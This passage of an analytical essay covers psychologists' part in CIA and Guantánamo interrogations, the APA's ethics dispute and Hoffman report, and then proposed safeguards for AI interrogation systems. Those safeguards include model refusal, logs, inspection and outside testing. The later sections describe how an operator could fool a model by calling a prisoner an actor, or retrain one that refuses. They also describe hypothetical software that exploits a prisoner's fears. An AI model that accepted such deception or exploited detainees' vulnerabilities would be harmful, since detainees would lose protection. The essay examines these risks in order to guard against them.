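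The Senate committee's summary, published in December 2014, counted at least 119 prisoners in the programme, of whom at least 39 underwent the harsh techniques. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. The committee found that neither psychologist had ever been an interrogator or had specialist knowledge of al-Qaeda. The two psychologists formed a company in 2005, and the CIA paid it $81 million under a contract that could have been worth more than $180 million. The CIA ended the contract in 2009.

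The committee also found that the techniques were ineffective, noting that seven of the 39 prisoners gave no intelligence while in CIA custody. The CIA disputed this, as did Mitchell and the committee's Republicans, who complained that the staff had relied on documents and had not interviewed the officers involved. But the agency conceded that nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained the same information. This undermines any claim that the techniques were necessary, though it does not prove that they never worked.

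### The behavioural science teams at Guantánamo

The Army formed its first behavioural science consultation team at Guantánamo in June 2002. Its main members were a psychiatrist, Paul Burney, and a psychologist, John Leso, who had expected to treat American soldiers for stress. Neither had supported interrogations before. In September they attended a course with SERE staff at Fort Bragg, and in October they wrote a memorandum proposing three categories of increasingly harsh pressure. They also warned that physical or other adverse methods were likely to produce inaccurate information and increase resistance.

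The proposals had more influence than the warning. On 2 December Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved many of the techniques that Guantánamo's commanders had requested, including using a prisoner's phobias, such as a fear of dogs, to cause stress. He withdrew the general approval six weeks later. In the meantime, interrogators used harsh methods on Mohammed al-Qahtani, a Saudi they suspected of planning to join the September 2001 hijackers. Their log records that Leso suggested putting him in a swivel chair to keep him awake and stop him from fixing his eyes on one spot.

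Some interrogators learned about prisoners' fears from medical records. Former interrogators told *The New York Times* in June 2005 that advisers had passed on one prisoner's severe fear of the dark, which was in his medical file, and had suggested ways to exploit it. A Pentagon spokesman would not discuss specific cases but suggested that medical ethics did not bind these advisers because they were acting as behavioural scientists rather than treating patients. Even if that were right, the doctor who recorded the phobia had been treating a patient. A prisoner who learned that interrogators had been given his medical information would have good reason to hide his symptoms from the next doctor.

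### The 2002 ethics code and the 2005 task force

In 2002 the American Psychological Association revised its ethics code. The new Standard 1.02 required psychologists to try to resolve any conflict between their ethical duties and the law, regulations or "other governing legal authority". If that failed, they could follow the law or the order. Critics called this a Nuremberg defence, after the Nazi defendants who said they had only obeyed orders.

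Hoffman and colleagues found that the association had not changed the standard to help the government's interrogators, although many critics suspected it had. The committee revising the code proposed the change in October 2000, almost a year before the attacks, and was mainly thinking of psychologists who received court orders to hand over patients' records. Its members had discussed the Nuremberg problem in connection with a neighbouring standard, but they apparently never asked whether it applied to this one.

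Press reports about Guantánamo then forced the association to decide whether psychologists could assist interrogations at all. It appointed a ten-member task force. Six members came from the military or worked for the Defense Department, three did not, and the chair had no vote. About 70% of the 111 people nominated had no such connection. The day before the selection meeting, Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo, gave the association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, a letter naming five of the six military and Defense Department members. Dunivin was married to Russ Newman, a senior official of the association who later joined the task force's discussions as an observer.

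The task force met for two and a half days in June 2005. Behnke wrote most of its report during the meeting, in close consultation with Morgan Banks, an Army psychologist who headed a SERE programme. The task force concluded that psychologists could ethically assist national security interrogations if they took no part in torture or cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment and tried to keep the methods "safe, legal, ethical and effective". Banks had already used the same four words in a draft Army policy.

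An early version would have barred psychologists from advising on techniques that cause psychological distress, except for purposes such as preventing violence. Several military members found even this too strict. Banks handwrote a replacement that only asked psychologists to remember that the person under interrogation might be innocent or know nothing useful. The final report also omitted the code's best-known principle, that psychologists take care to do no harm.

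Banks argued that a psychologist needed access to a prisoner's medical records to protect him. For example, an interrogator might offer a cooperative prisoner a candy bar without knowing that he was diabetic. The task force accepted this argument and banned only the use of records against a prisoner's safety and well-being. Gregg Bloche, a psychiatrist and law professor, urged Behnke to ban access altogether because the potential for abuse was so great. Bloche had the better argument, because a doctor outside the interrogation could have warned the interrogator about sugar without telling him anything else about the prisoner.

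Michael Wessells, one of the three members from outside the Defense Department, wanted the report to specify which techniques were forbidden. Behnke promised him a casebook of examples within four to six months. The casebook never appeared, and Wessells resigned. In the meantime, the association's board had declared an emergency over bad publicity and made the report official policy less than a week after the meeting. Long-serving board members could recall almost no other emergencies apart from urgent financial decisions.

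### The psychiatrists' rule and the members' vote

The American Psychiatric Association took a much stricter position in May 2006. It said that no psychiatrist should participate directly in interrogating anyone in custody, whether for the military or the police. Direct participation included being in the room, suggesting questions, and advising on techniques for a particular prisoner. Psychiatrists could still give general training, for instance on the effects of certain interrogation conditions. The American Medical Association adopted a similar policy the next month.

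The psychiatrists' rule was easier to apply than the psychologists' because it depended on what the professional did, not on how much the prisoner suffered. A psychiatrist did not have to decide whether a fourth night without sleep was degrading, because the rule barred him from giving any advice on that prisoner's sleep. It also barred him from advising an interrogator to be kinder to a particular prisoner, which the military members of the psychologists' task force considered too great a drawback.

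The teams continued their work after the psychiatrists' decision. In June 2006 the Pentagon issued an instruction that normally reserved the advisory role for psychologists and allowed psychiatrists only when no qualified psychologist was available. William Winkenwerder, the assistant defence secretary who issued it, said that the psychologists' "clear support" had influenced the decision. The psychiatrists' refusal thus created jobs for psychologists, an outcome that Hoffman and colleagues found the psychologists' association had wanted.

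Many members of the association disagreed with its leaders. In 2008 they used a petition to force a vote on barring psychologists from places that hold people in violation of international law or the US Constitution, unless the psychologists work for the prisoners or for an independent human rights body. The measure passed by 8,792 votes to 6,157. But the association did not add the ban to its enforceable ethics code, so a psychologist who stayed at Guantánamo risked no penalty. In 2010 the association amended Standard 1.02 so that nobody could use the standard to justify violating human rights, and in 2013 it rescinded the task force's report.

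### The Hoffman report

In 2014 the journalist James Risen alleged in a book that the American Psychological Association had worked with the government to support abusive interrogations. The association hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His team reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people, but could not compel testimony or see classified records.

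Hoffman and colleagues concluded in July 2015 that association officials, mainly Behnke, had colluded with defence officials to keep the ethics rules loose. The main motive was to please the Defense Department, which employed many psychologists and funded their research. The officials also wanted good publicity and more work for the profession. For at least three years after the task force met, Behnke regularly asked Banks to approve the association's statements on interrogation before their release. He told him in one email that "discretion about prior review is essential". From 2006 Behnke also taught ethics on the Army's course for interrogation advisers, and he never told the board.

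The investigators found that association officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided learning more, but did not find that they knew about the CIA's programme of harsh techniques. The association also had extensive contacts with the CIA, and in 2003 it helped organise a conference on deception that Mitchell and Jessen attended. The investigators saw no sign that anyone there had described the CIA's actual methods, or that these contacts had influenced the 2005 task force.

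Readers drew different conclusions from the Hoffman report. Physicians for Human Rights' *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman Report* says that association officials had advised the CIA on certain torture practices and helped to shield the programme from ethical challenges. A reply reproduced on Throckmorton's blog stresses what Hoffman did not find, including any collusion over the 2002 code. Both accounts have some basis in the report, but the *Preliminary Statement* goes further than the investigators' own summary, in which the evidence about the association is much stronger on the Defense Department than on the CIA.

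Nadine Kaslow, a former president of the association who sat on the committee overseeing the inquiry, told Psychiatric News that she felt "genuinely apologetic" for psychologists' involvement in abusive interrogation and for the association's failure to listen to its critics.

### The psychologists' replies

Banks denied the charge against him. In a response collected on the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report* page, he suggested that Hoffman's report resembled a prosecutor's argument to a grand jury, which presents only one side. He and other military psychologists said they had worked to prevent abuse. They also argued that the Defense Department's rules prohibited abuse by 2005, so an ethics policy that matched those rules did not permit torture.

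This argument depends on what the rules prohibited. Hoffman and colleagues found that the existing guidance was general and did not rule out stress positions or sleep deprivation. Banks told them that some stress positions were safe and could be proper, giving the push-up position as an example. The emails are strong evidence that the two sides coordinated in secret, but the evidence about motive is weaker, because an officer could sincerely believe that vague rules and a psychologist in the room would protect prisoners better than a ban.

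There is some evidence for that belief. Michael Gelles, chief psychologist of the Navy's criminal investigation service, learned in late 2002 how interrogators were treating al-Qahtani and objected. His service took the matter to the Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, who pressed the Pentagon until Rumsfeld withdrew his approval of the techniques. Gelles therefore helped to stop abuse, but he worked for a separate organisation with its own superiors and was not advising the interrogators he complained about.

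Larry James, an Army psychologist who went to Guantánamo in 2003, also said he had improved conditions there. In his 2008 memoir, *Fixing Hell*, he describes finding an interrogator and three guards struggling to force a prisoner into a pink nightgown. James poured himself coffee and watched for a while, hoping the situation would improve, before he intervened. His presence ended the episode, but his delay shows how reluctant a monitor can be to interrupt colleagues, even when the mistreatment is obvious.

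After receiving comments, Hoffman's team issued a revised edition in September 2015, *Independent Review Report* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), which corrected some errors and listed the changes. In 2017 Banks, Behnke, Dunivin, James and Newman, who were among those the report had criticised most, sued Hoffman, his law firm and the association for defamation. An Ohio court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and they sued again in Washington. A judge there dismissed the claims in 2020 under a law meant to protect speech on public issues. An appeals panel ruled for the psychologists in 2023 because that law had unlawfully restricted their access to evidence, but early in 2024 the full appeals court set aside the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case. None of these rulings decided whether Hoffman's findings were accurate.

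Psychologists also disagreed about the findings of Hoffman's review, according to *In the Immediate Wake of Hoffman's Independent Review* (2020), a study of how psychologists and the public saw them.

### The 2015 ban and the attempt to relax it

In August 2015 the association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from conducting, supervising, attending or otherwise assisting national security interrogations. James cast the only vote against. The ban also bars psychologists from advising on detention conditions that might make such an interrogation easier. It does not cover ordinary police work in the United States, where suspects have constitutional protections. The Amplifier, a newsletter of the association's media psychologists, mentions two of these protections, the right against self-incrimination and the right to effective legal counsel.

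The ban led the military to withdraw psychologists from much of their work with detainees at Guantánamo by the end of 2015. In January 2016 Brad Carson, a senior Pentagon official, sent the association a letter, which the Society for Military Psychology has published, asking it to reconsider, but the association kept the ban. However, an association can discipline only its own members, and Mitchell had resigned in 2006.

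The 2018 proposal to relax the policy concerned treatment rather than interrogation. The association's rules barred military psychologists from providing therapy to prisoners at sites such as Guantánamo, but allowed psychologists working for the prisoners or for an independent human rights group to do so. Supporters argued that the rules left sick men without care, since independent psychologists rarely got in. Opponents replied that prisoners had no reason to confide in an officer of the force that held them, especially after interrogators had used medical files. The council rejected the proposal. Both sides had a point, but the better solution was to admit independent psychologists, which only the government could do.

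### Why the safeguards failed

The psychologists had an ethics code, legal advice, medical monitoring and a complaints procedure. These safeguards failed partly because the rules left their limits to the government they were supposed to restrain. The KUBARK manual had told interrogators that the legality of their methods depended on the law of the country where they worked. The 2005 task force similarly banned torture without defining it, when the US government had defined it very narrowly. Wessells asked the task force to adopt the standards of the Geneva Conventions whatever the government's position was. The military members answered that they could not publicly oppose their own government, and Gerald Koocher, the association's president-elect, called international law a "distraction". Officers on duty may have no better answer, which was a good reason not to give them a majority on the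 task force.

The policy also gave each psychologist two conflicting jobs, which were to protect the prisoner by stopping an interrogator who went too far and to help make the interrogation effective. Banks and Behnke defended the first job by pointing to SERE training, where psychologists watch for instructors who get carried away. But nobody in SERE training needs the prisoner's information, so the psychologist loses nothing by stopping the exercise. At Guantánamo, the psychologist's superiors wanted intelligence, and he had to keep working with the interrogators he monitored. Hoffman and colleagues thought that expecting him to do both jobs was "either naïve or intentionally disingenuous". They pointed out that the task force could have limited psychologists to monitoring, but that neither the military nor the association wanted this.

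KUBARK had given psychiatrists a similar role, advising that one be present during severe regression to make sure the damage was reversible. A professional's presence could make an interrogator more willing to go further. After 2001 it also had legal value, because the Justice Department had advised that an interrogator could, by consulting experts, show that he did not intend severe mental harm. Hoffman's team found no evidence that association officials had this advice in mind when they wrote their policy.

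People with a stake in the outcome carried out much of the review. According to the Senate committee, Mitchell and Jessen assessed whether prisoners could psychologically withstand further interrogation, including some they were interrogating themselves. They also evaluated the success of the programme that was paying them. When CIA colleagues complained in 2003 that Mitchell's role was unethical, he obtained an opinion from Melvin Gravitz, a psychologist and longtime CIA contractor. Gravitz advised reading the ethics code flexibly and giving weight to protecting the nation, and Mitchell continued in the role. Two years later, Gravitz attended the task force's meeting as an observer.

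The association's disciplinary system was no more independent. Hoffman and colleagues found that its ethics office had interpreted the procedural rules in favour of accused national security psychologists and not investigated complaints fully. The office did not pursue a complaint against Mitchell. It closed the case against Leso without charges at the end of 2013, about seven years after receiving the complaint.

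Secrecy made all of these problems harder to correct. Before the task force met, Jean Maria Arrigo, another of the three outside members, asked whether any association could enforce ethics rules on classified work. Koocher dismissed the question. A CIA prisoner could not file a complaint, and a colleague who saw abuse could not lawfully describe it to an ethics committee without clearance.

Much of the record is still closed. The Senate committee's full report is 6,700 pages long, and The Intercept (2024) reported that it was still secret ten years after the committee sent it to the White House, because an appeals court had dismissed a lawsuit seeking its release. On 21 July 2026, a federal judge issued an opinion in *Leopold v. Central Intelligence Agency* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), a case about documents cited in the committee's published summary, some of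 which the agency had withheld or redacted.

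## Safeguards for questioning by machine

Juan Méndez, the UN Special Rapporteur on torture from 2010 to 2016, saw that laws against abuse had not stopped interrogators from abusing people. In 2016 he proposed to the UN General Assembly a standard for what interrogators should do instead. Specialists in policing, intelligence, psychology and law spent four years writing the *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (Association for the Prevention of Torture, 2021), usually known as the Méndez Principles. The steering committee included Perez-Sales and Mark Fallon, a former official of the Navy investigative service that had objected to al-Qahtani's treatment at Guantánamo.

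The Principles are not a treaty and do not bind states, but a 2024 United Nations police manual describes them as the minimum international requirements for good practice when police or soldiers interview people.

### What the Méndez Principles require

The Principles cover questioning by soldiers and intelligence officers as well as police. The interviewing method should stay the same in armed conflict, though some legal safeguards may differ. Under this method, interviewers plan the session and limit its length, explain the procedure, and ask the person to describe events in his own words without interruption. They then ask about gaps and compare his account with what they already know. They aim to get accurate information, whether or not it includes a confession.

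Interviewers may not deceive or manipulate anyone, even with "partial truths", and must respect a continuing refusal to talk. An army that adopted these rules would give up methods it may lawfully use, since Siebert considers ruses lawful and Article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention lets a captor go on asking. The drafters also suggest that an interviewer may hold back evidence until the person has given his account, because the person might otherwise just repeat what he was told. That is sensible, but it means telling him only part of the truth, so the drafters probably meant to forbid only partial truths that mislead.

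### The evidence for rapport

*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 laboratory experiments in which researchers accused participants of wrongdoing and knew who was guilty. Some interviewers used an accusatorial approach, which presumes guilt and presses for a confession, for example by playing down the consequences or inventing evidence. Others used an information-gathering approach, with rapport and open questions. Still others used direct questioning, simply asking for an answer or a signature.

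| Comparison | Outcome | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusatorial against information-gathering | False confessions | 4.41 (1.77 to 10.97) | Moderate |
| Accusatorial against direct questioning | False confessions | 3.03 (1.83 to 5.02) | Moderate |
| Information-gathering against direct questioning | True confessions | 2.43 (1.29 to 4.59) | Moderate |
| Accusatorial against information-gathering | True confessions | 0.55 (0.29 to 1.05) | Low |

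An odds ratio above 1 means that the approach named first produced more confessions of that kind. If one innocent person in ten confessed under information-gathering, a ratio of 4.41 would mean that about one in three confessed under the accusatorial approach. The last result in the table is not statistically significant, so the experiments give stronger evidence that pressure produces false confessions than that it reduces true ones.

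Most of the participants were American college students, and obtaining a confession is different from obtaining military intelligence, such as the location of an artillery battery. *Validity and effectiveness of interrogation techniques* (2024), a review of 60 studies in the journal *Military Psychology*, is more relevant to military questioning. It found that building rapport, presenting evidence and helping people to remember improved the amount and accuracy of information. The evidence was insufficient to judge whether four other groups of techniques work.

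Field studies involve real suspects, but researchers usually cannot tell who is lying. Laurence Alison's team analysed 804 tapes of British police interviews with 75 terrorism suspects, according to the University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows*. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course*, by Russano, Meissner and colleagues, reports that Alison's research linked rapport to more cooperation, more verifiable information and fewer attempts to resist questioning.

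Russano's team also studied 149 interviews by 43 investigators in Arizona and Kansas, some conducted before a five-day course and some after it. The transcript raters did not know whether an interview came before or after the course. Investigators used more of the recommended methods after the course, and suspects cooperated and disclosed more when investigators used more of these methods. However, the study had no untrained comparison group, and an interviewer may find it easier to build rapport with a suspect who is already cooperating. All the suspects had also waived their right to silence, so the study provides little evidence about prisoners who have decided not to talk.

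Jane Goodman-Delahunty's team asked interrogators and 30 detainees, most held on suspicion of terrorism, to recall a particular session. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that early disclosure was 14 times more likely when there was rapport. This figure depends on people's memories of sessions they may have had reasons to present favourably.

The evidence is good enough to reject accusatorial pressure as a way of getting reliable answers. It is less useful to a developer who wants to build rapport into software, partly because researchers disagree on what rapport is. *Exploring the Use of Rapport in Professional Information-Gathering Contexts* (Gabbert and colleagues, 2020) identifies "vague and divergent definitions" as a problem. A developer who chose the wrong definition could produce a system that scored well on rapport by flattering prisoners.

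### Whether software could follow the Principles

Software could do much of what the drafters ask. It can wait through a long silence, avoid leading questions if its developers have trained it well, and explain a prisoner's rights in his own language as often as he likes. Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation* describes a study that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in March 2026. The company's AI interviewer collected views on AI from nearly 81,000 people in 70 languages. The study is good evidence that software can conduct open-ended interviews on a large scale, but the participants were not prisoners and had no military secrets to protect.

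Rapport is a bigger problem. The Méndez Principles call for "genuine empathy" and for finding common ground "without false pretences". They use empathy to mean understanding another person's perspective and appreciating his emotions, which involves feeling as well as thought. Software can often work out what a prisoner is worried about, but a captor has no basis for telling him that the software shares the feeling. If the system in setting B said that it knew what it was like to miss home, the statement would be a false pretence, even if the prisoner found it comforting. The system could still be patient and courteous, and even joke, without inventing personal experiences. Setting B is lawful, but only this restrained version would satisfy the Principles.

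Interviewers must also postpone a session if the person seems exhausted or traumatised. Software that reads only text could easily miss a man shaking in his chair. A camera might detect this, but the captors could also use it to find out what frightens him.

The Principles define an interview as a conversation in which one *person* seeks information from another. A government could use that wording to argue that questioning by a machine is not an interview, but the argument would be poor because the Principles also warn officials against "informal talks" that get round the safeguards. Such arguments are still likely. Melzer and his co-author Steven Barela warned in 2021 that states would probably look for psychological methods that erode a person's will without seeming coercive. For example, the gentle questions about a daughter in a transcript from setting C could pass for rapport.

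### Legal review before use and after each change

Hackett and Comninos argue that a state cannot meet its duty to respect the Geneva Conventions unless it reviews the legality of AI tools before using them on detainees. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must already review new weapons and methods of warfare, and could use the same staff to review AI tools. An army must repeat the review when it uses the tool for another purpose or under another legal regime. Retraining an automated interrogator or replacing its underlying model should also require a new review, because either could change what the system says to detainees.

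A competent reviewer would catch setting C if the specification mentioned prisoners' fears, and should also object to a system that measures success by how much prisoners talk, even if the specification looks harmless. But a review before use can miss behaviour that appears only with real prisoners. Military exercises do not solve this problem, because role-players, like laboratory volunteers, know they will go home.

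Hackett and Comninos, two ICRC officials, suggest "shadow testing", in which a system runs alongside a real operation without influencing any decision. An automated interrogator could listen to a human interview and record the questions it would have asked. Reviewers would learn whether it would have brought up the man's daughter, but not how he would have answered or what the software would have done next. Most of the harm in setting C occurs in these later exchanges. The software could also compile a vulnerability profile of a real prisoner during the test, so the two officials are too optimistic in considering such testing free of risk to people's rights.

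The reviewers may also apply the wrong standard. According to the article that UNDEF reposted, early American policies on responsible AI in national security focused on accuracy, privacy and bias and ignored psychological impact. Setting C could pass such a review, particularly if it exploited prisoners' fears accurately and without bias. Legal review also failed to stop the CIA's methods, which Justice Department lawyers approved in 2002. Publishing the rules that a system must follow would at least let outside lawyers find such mistakes.

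### Decisions reserved for humans

The ICRC's rule that humans must make legal determinations applies even when AI recommends an answer. In an interrogation, these would include whether a detainee is fit for questioning, whether he has become a criminal suspect, and whether guards may isolate him. The rule would forbid a version of setting D in which the software controlled the cell lights and the lock.

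It might not stop setting D as described, because the guards formally make each decision but follow the software. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports on research at Wharton, an American business school, in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". An army could reduce this problem by making guards record their decisions and reasons before they see any recommendation. Better still, it could stop using interrogation software to make recommendations about sleep.

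Before an interrogation, a human can list the subjects the software may raise and leave out the detainee's family. A human who had to approve each remark during the conversation would be conducting the interrogation himself.

Detainees also need explanations, especially interned civilians, who have a right to challenge their internment. Hackett and Comninos think that a system that cannot give internees meaningful reasons for their detention is unlikely to comply with humanitarian law. If a captor kept a woman interned because software had rated her answers evasive, and no officer could explain the rating, she could not meaningfully challenge her internment.

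### A human who can stop the session

Bradley Moss wants an observer, who would help most with sudden, visible harm, such as a panic attack or a system that starts issuing threats. But Herb Lin warned that the observer might approve of the abuse, in which case he would be no help.

The psychologists' record supports Lin, because Leso and Mitchell helped with interrogations they could have restrained. Gelles, who helped stop abuse, belonged to a separate service and had no stake in the interrogators' success. A supervisor of an automated interrogator should likewise answer to someone outside the interrogation unit. The Méndez Principles also call for a duty to report ill-treatment and protection against reprisals, both of which an officer would need before accusing his own army.

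Making the supervisor independent would not fully answer Lin's objection. A medic from another command may have lost friends to the prisoner's unit and feel that the prisoner deserves whatever the machine says to him. A conscientious supervisor still sees only the sessions on his shift, and in setting C the pattern takes weeks to appear. He may also be watching twenty screens at once if the army bought the software to save staff.

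The army could also give the prisoner a button that stops the session, a real version of the off switch that the CIA joked about in 1983. The Principles already let a person ask for a break and refuse to continue. The button would work even if every official wanted the session to go on. Guards could still punish him for pressing it, but Article 17 forbids that, and keeping a log of each press beside a log of his treatment would make the punishment easier to prove. Some prisoners would press the button at once, as interrogators will object, but those prisoners had probably already decided not to talk.

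### Complete logs

The Principles recommend audiovisual recording of whole interviews, with both people in the picture. When software asks the questions, investigators would also need the model's version, its hidden instructions, its measure of success, anything it inferred about the prisoner and any advice it gave to guards. With these records, they could show that the system in setting C mentioned the daughter after refusals and not at random.

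Logs do not cover what happens outside the session. The transcript of a polite interrogation will not show that guards woke the man every hour the night before, so investigators must compare it with the custody record, including meals, cell moves and time with other prisoners.

Officials can also destroy logs. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, including Abu Zubaydah's. An army should therefore send a sealed copy of its logs to a body it does not control, such as a court or a parliamentary inspector. Many of the prisoner's answers will contain military secrets, so the army could withhold most of them until there was a specific complaint. An inspector looking for abuse could still learn a great deal from the software's messages and the time of each message.

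### Inspection from outside

Under Article 126 of the Third Geneva Convention, ICRC delegates may visit prisoners of war wherever they are and talk to them without witnesses. The captor may delay a visit only temporarily and only for imperative military necessity. In civil wars, the ICRC can only offer its services. States that have joined the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture must let national inspectors make unannounced visits, see files and interview staff.

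Visitors are good at detecting isolation, lost sleep and fear, so they would probably uncover setting D. They might miss setting C, because the prisoner could tell them truthfully that the machine is polite and asks about his family, and he may not have noticed when it does so.

Inspectors would need people who understand the software, and the right to question it themselves, to find the pattern. An inspector could play a homesick prisoner, refuse to answer, and see how the software responds. Inspectors would also need to check that they were testing the same version that had questioned the prisoners. They could do this by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the one in the logs. Neither the Geneva Conventions nor the Optional Protocol mentions such tests, though the right to see files could be a starting point.

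### Separation from medical records

Under the Principles, authorities should keep medical data confidential and deny non-medical staff access "except on a need-to-know basis". That exception is too loose for interrogation, since Banks could have cited it in his argument about the diabetic prisoner. A doctor could instead give interrogators only instructions, such as "no sweets" or "no session longer than 30 minutes", without disclosing the diagnosis. The software should have no connection to the medical database.

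Keeping medical files from interrogators would have prevented the reported use of a Guantánamo prisoner's file to exploit his fear of the dark. But software could still infer a condition from what a prisoner says, for example if he mentions nightmares and keeps asking for the light to stay on. The captors would also have to prevent the system from storing such inferences or using them to choose what to ask about.

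The interviewing guidelines call for interviewers to assess a prisoner's vulnerabilities and record them in full, so that they can provide support such as an interpreter. This record could contain nearly the same information as a profile built to exploit those vulnerabilities, and it protects the prisoner only while nobody uses it against him. That is a good reason to store it with his medical records and pass on only the instructions for support.

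### Refusal by a model

Professionals can refuse to take part in abuse, and their professional bodies can discipline them if they agree. Developers can also train a model to refuse, and that refusal could apply at once in every camp that uses the model, without anyone having to risk a career.

But the army can retrain a model that refuses, if it has a copy, or replace it with one that complies, much as the Pentagon turned from psychiatrists to psychologists in 2006. Replacing a model would usually be easier than finding another profession to do the work. No one can strike a model off a professional register, so any penalty has to fall on the people who changed it.

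An operator could also mislead the model by telling it that the prisoner is an actor. The claim would be plausible because the US Army uses AI in exercises with simulated interrogations. Training the model to believe the operator would leave the prisoner unprotected, but if it refused all interrogations described as exercises, it would be useless for legitimate ones.

A model's refusal to continue questioning is most useful against a guard or junior officer who cannot alter the software. It may also serve as evidence later. If the logs record that a model refused to continue because the prisoner was in distress, and that an officer then switched to another model, the officer will find it hard to claim that he did not know about the distress.

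### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can prohibit certain uses of their models through contracts and usage policies, but they can enforce these prohibitions only if they learn what customers are doing. According to Washington Technology, Anthropic officials found out only afterwards that the US military had used their tools to plan its raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026. A company would find it at least as hard to detect the use of its model in an interrogation at a closed camp.

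Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of the dispute. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

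The courts have split because Hegseth relied on two different laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

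The dispute was not about prisoners, and neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions would stop an army from using Claude to interrogate a captured foreign soldier. A term allowing "any lawful use" would still matter a great deal in interrogation, because in practice the Pentagon's own lawyers would be the first to decide what is lawful, and a court might never hear the question. The lawyers could hardly approve setting D for a prisoner of war, but they might approve setting C by comparing it to the Army manual's "emotional love" approach. A supplier that thought they were wrong would have little basis in the contract for objecting.

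The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier with its own idea of ethics could disable a system that soldiers depend on. This argument is much stronger for air defence than for interrogation, where a human officer can take over if the software stops. It also depends on government lawyers interpreting the law honestly, and their 2002 advice to the CIA gives reason to doubt that they will.

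A contract could name a published standard, such as the Méndez Principles, and an outside arbiter with a security clearance, so that neither side makes the decision. The Pentagon would probably resist, but it already accepts that Congress can limit its interrogators to a published manual.

### A ban or a limited permission

States could forbid automated questioning of detainees altogether, or they could permit a version of setting A in which the software identifies itself as a machine, asks open questions on approved subjects, reads no bodily signals, keeps no profile of the prisoner's vulnerabilities and stops when the prisoner asks it to.

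The best argument for a ban is that outsiders could check it. An inspector who found a chatbot questioning prisoners could identify a violation without reading code or judging how much anyone had suffered. The psychiatrists' rule of 2006 had the same advantage. A limited permission is far easier to abuse, because settings A and C could be the same program with different instructions, and a captor could change the instructions after the inspectors left. A ban would also deprive armies of little demonstrated benefit, since no published study appears to show that software gets more accurate information from detainees than a trained human.

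The best argument for permission is that setting A is lawful and some human interrogators are dreadful. The Ukrainian sergeant whom Russian officers subjected to hours of electric shocks would have been much better off if a machine had questioned him politely. Governments that torture would ignore a ban, so it would mostly bind those likely to use the software decently. Software could also help when an army is short of qualified people, as the US Army was at Abu Ghraib. A farmer detained by mistake might go home sooner if he did not have to wait a week for someone who speaks his language.

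Limited permission is a better rule than a ban for criminal suspects who have a lawyer, a judge and a regulator able to examine the system. Suspects in the EU should have these protections once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. For wartime detainees, a ban is better for now, because most have no lawyer during questioning and nobody outside the army has a clear right to test the software. Human interrogators also work without such checks, but a bad method spreads among them slowly, through training and example, whereas one software update could bring it to every camp on the same day.

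States could replace the ban with limited permission once captors let inspectors test the running software and keep copies of the logs. Until then, armies could use software for translation and transcription, and perhaps to suggest questions to a human interrogator. But the ban would have to cover an officer who merely reads the software's questions aloud.
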